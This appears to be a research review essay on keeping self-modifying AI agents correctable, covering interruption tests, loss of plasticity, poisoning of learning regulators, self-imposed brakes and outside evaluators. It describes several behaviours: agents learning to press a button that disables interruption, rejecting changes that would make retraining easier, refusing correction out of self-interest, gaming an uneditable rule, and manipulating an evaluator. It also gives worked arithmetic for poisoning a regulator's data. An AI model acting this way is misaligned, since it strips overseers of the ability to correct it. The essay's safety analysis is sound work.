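Suppose the coin is 6 steps away and random moves increase that to 60. A sober agent earns 50 − 6 = 44, while one that drinks earns 5 + 50 − 60 = −5. An agent trained by Q-learning drank the whisky anyway. When the researchers replaced Q-learning with a similar rule called Sarsa, the agent learned to avoid it. The rules differ in how they estimate what an action is worth:

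Q-learning: reward + γ · (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin afterwards. Sarsa takes the random moves into account. An agent that chose its own learning rate could make the same mistake as Q-learning if it assumed it would act perfectly after the change.

Learning from actual behaviour protects an agent from the whisky, but it can also give the agent a reason to avoid being stopped. In another of the tests, the agent's route passes through a cell that stops it half the time, and the agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button. A2C, an agent that also learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button. The Q-learning agent was indifferent to the interruptions, as theory predicts.

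Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these tests to four language models. All four scored between 43.8 and 47.9 on whisky and gold, where the estimated maximum was about 45, and the researchers call the test nearly solved. But a language model has no exploration rate of its own, so whisky can impair it only if the test software replaces its moves with random ones. GPT-5-mini's score of 47.9 may mean that the model took the whisky and still went straight to the coin.

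In the interruption test, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure of safety, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. An agent can therefore look corrigible because it has misunderstood the situation, and might behave differently once it understands.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

An agent can also become hard to correct without any motive to resist. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that passing safety tests today is not enough for an agent that can modify itself. It must also be "teachable", meaning that after any changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still learn from new human information, including corrections. They describe a learner as having five parts:

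| Part | What it determines | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | What it can represent | It can't distinguish a quiet pump from a greased sensor |
| Update rule | How strongly evidence changes it | It gives engineers' corrections almost no weight |
| Meta-decision layer | Which changes to itself it accepts | It rejects changes that would make it easier to retrain |
| Internal state | What it remembers | It loses its record of past corrections |
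| Reward interface | What it counts as success | It counts sensor readings instead of working pumps |

They argue that most current safety methods address the reward and the internal state. An agent that can alter the other three parts could make those methods ineffective. Suppose the agent adopts any change that raises its reward, and each change also happens to halve the weight it gives to corrections. After ten changes, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent still does its job and runs its updates, so ordinary tests might not detect the loss.

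Corrections can also fail because there are too few of them. A large model can learn each one as an exception, so the robot stops greasing one sensor but keeps greasing the others.

The paper suggests that self-modifying agents will tend to become less teachable because corrections often reduce their reward. This is plausible, but the paper's small experiment doesn't test it. The researchers trained two classifiers on the same synthetic task, stopping one at a fixed budget and the other at 2.4 times that budget. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. The generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) rose from 0.030 ± 0.034 to 0.058 ± 0.037. The average gap nearly doubled, but the ranges overlap heavily.

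Wang and colleagues then gave both classifiers the same corrective training, which raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second, again with overlapping ranges. Neither classifier changed its own learning rule, so the experiment shows at most an effect of longer training. The researchers call it a toy illustration.

### Networks that stop learning by themselves

There is much stronger evidence that ordinary networks lose plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to tell two kinds of object apart, using a new pair for each of a long series of equally difficult tasks. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they learned about as badly as a linear model, and some did worse. This differs from forgetting because the networks struggled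 to learn new tasks, not to remember old ones.

A simulated ant trained with PPO had the same problem. Even when conditions stayed the same, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and so did continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. Adam and some other popular methods made the loss of plasticity worse.

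Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a temporary copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

The smallest models started to learn Vietnamese more slowly right after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model did so after the seventh. The largest model first became more than 1.5% better at learning it, and declined much later. The delay grew more slowly than model size, so the team expects that size alone will not prevent the slowdown. That is a long extrapolation, because today's large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. Training already included weight decay, so shrinking the weights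 was not enough to prevent the slowdown in these models.

A regulator could misclassify this decline as stability, since a network with many inactive units may have small gradients and updates. If the network has lost its plasticity, restoring the normal learning rate may not make it learn again. A trust variable that stays near zero is a different fault, but it also leaves the system unable to learn from a correction.

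### Testing whether corrections still work

Wang and colleagues propose directly measuring how well a system responds to correction. In a corrective-batch test, developers give the system a fixed set of corrections and check how much its behaviour changes. For the robot, developers could train a copy on examples of tampering with one type of sensor and see whether it leaves other types alone. The Vietnamese test measures general learning ability in much the same way, but it adds an eighth to the cost of each training cycle. A small set of corrections would cost far less.

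Developers could then set a learnability floor, a minimum response that the system must maintain. A two-gate rule would accept a change only if it maintains or improves performance and keeps the system above the floor. Unlike Or's moving average, a fixed floor doesn't drop during a slow decline. However, it covers only the kinds of correction in the test.

The paper also recommends a protected plasticity reserve, such as a set of parameters that only corrective training may change. This would stop everyday learning from using up the capacity needed for corrections. But the reserve could also give an attacker a direct way to change the system, so developers would need to control who can use it.

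### Attacking the regulator through its data

An outsider may be able to control a regulator just by supplying data, without access to its settings. One method is to set off false alarms. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes attackers who send a security system so much junk that its operator turns it off. If a regulator freezes learning automatically, an attacker could use false alarms to stop learning without having to persuade an operator.

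The self-doubt agent would be vulnerable to this because its trust falls faster than it rises. If an attacker made 40% of the readings bad, trust would change by 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.008 per update on average and fall from 1 to 0 in about 125 updates.

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) consider systems that retrain when the data seem to have changed. False data can make such a system adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its response to a real one. They say existing detectors can't distinguish genuine changes from malicious imitations, and propose a detector designed to resist such attacks.

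An attacker can also steer the learner with data that stays below the alarm threshold. Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that stores the average of past data and accepts any new point within distance r of that average. The attacker repeatedly adds a point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. If each new point has a weight of 1/100, it moves the average by r/100, so 500 points move it by 5r. If the detector instead weights all past data equally and starts with 100 points, the same shift takes about 14,700 points, but the detector also becomes slow to learn about real changes.

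These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, honest data pull the average back. When honest points centre on the original average and the detector accepts all of them, the shift levels off at:

shift = r · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the average by only about 0.11r, so limiting how much any one source contributes is a useful defence. Kloft and Laskov also show that an attacker gains less if the attack has to keep false alarms below a limit. But if the system enforced that limit by stopping learning, anyone who could cause false alarms could stop the system from learning.

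No one seems to have published a test of either attack on a regulator that sets a learning rate or a trust variable. The calculations show that such attacks are possible in principle, but not how well they would work on a real system.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

Some writers hope that an advanced AI would limit its own learning voluntarily. *Could Self-Awareness Naturally Regulate Superintelligence?* (Latta, 2025) suggests that a system able to model itself might develop four "recursive brakes" on self-improvement. The system would change gradually to preserve its identity, make only changes it was confident would work, reject changes that violated its values, and keep its abilities from outgrowing its understanding. Latta presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

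Brakes like these would protect bad values as well as good ones. If the robot already valued high sensor readings, the brakes would block an update that made it value working pumps instead, because the update would violate its existing values. Latta thinks preserving values would support corrigibility, but that is true only if the system already values being open to correction.

*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026) defines a built-in brake mathematically and tests it on models with up to 1,738 parameters. The brake is meant to preserve alignment "once achieved", so developers would still have to achieve it first.

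Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AIs would have good self-interested reasons not to improve themselves, because an improved AI could threaten the original just as an AI smarter than humans could threaten humans. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than people assume, but does not argue against careful regulation. If he is right, the same reasoning could lead an AI to refuse correction, because a corrected version might also have different goals.

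An online discussion of Salib's argument raises another difficulty. If an AI's goals changed while it was improving itself, the new version would want to keep the new goals, and the old version might not have been able to predict the change in time to stop.

### Putting the rule out of the agent's reach

Developers could instead use a fixed rule that the agent can't edit. Wang and colleagues consider this essential for a two-gate rule, because an agent that can edit the rule can remove it whenever it blocks a change. They suggest hardware limits, isolated testing of proposed changes, or approval by an external system, and acknowledge that each option has weaknesses.

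An agent may still be able to influence a rule it can't edit. If the regulator slows learning when errors vary, the robot can keep learning fast by servicing only the pumps it finds easy to predict. It might do this without understanding the regulator, because ordinary training rewarded that choice. A fixed rule also responds the same way to a correction and an attack if both cause the same jump in prediction errors.

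### An outside evaluator

An outside evaluator can test what a change does. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents one for language-model agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. The models' parameters stay fixed, so only these rules change. An external program tries each rule on up to three recorded failures and two protected cases, sessions where something previously worked. It keeps the rule if one failure improves by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measured score drops by that much.

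In 16 runs on three sets of tasks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program kept 1,244. It rejected 383 based on replayed sessions. Of these, 211 had fixed the original problem but made something else worse, so a regulator that checked only whether the problem was fixed would have kept them.

Some of those 211 rules may have been harmless. Replaying five sessions with four scores each gives 20 chances to see a drop. If random variation alone caused a large enough drop in each score 5% of the time, and the scores varied independently, the program would reject 64% of harmless rules. The team did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result.

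Agents with the harness completed more of their work, on average, than agents without it in all 16 comparisons. Only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance, but their consistent direction suggests a small real benefit. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. But the experiment can't show whether the gate caused this benefit, because the team did not test agents that kept every rule they wrote. The harness raised the total cost by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

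Testing rules one at a time did not prevent gradual decline. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. The agent started slightly ahead of the version without the harness and ended slightly behind, even though every rule had passed the test. The harness also retests the whole set of rules, but it uses only recorded failures and detects only drops of at least 0.05, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

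The design assumes the agent isn't trying to defeat it. Tayebati and colleagues do not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores its changes somewhere else, or proposes a rule whose harm the scores don't measure. Their results support using an outside evaluator to catch unintentional mistakes, but provide no evidence about an agent that acts to protect its goals.

### What people should decide

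Unlike these mechanisms, people can decide that the goal itself was wrong, but they can't review everything. The agents in the harness experiments proposed about 144 rules per run, which would take a reviewer 24 hours at ten minutes per rule. Changes to parameters are even harder to review.

A sensible division lets the agent propose changes and an outside program test them, while people control the thresholds, the evaluator and any restart after a freeze. People also need a way to apply corrections that the regulator can't slow down. They could test a correction on a copy of the agent first, then apply it at a fixed learning rate that doesn't depend on the trust variable. This override should require proof of identity, since an attacker could otherwise use it to bypass every other safeguard.

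People can also fail to use the control they have. The pilot of the X-15 could have disengaged its adaptive controller, but apparently forgot to. Developers therefore have to choose what happens when an alarm goes off and nobody responds. Freezing the robot's learning would be a reasonable default for a few days but a poor one for months.
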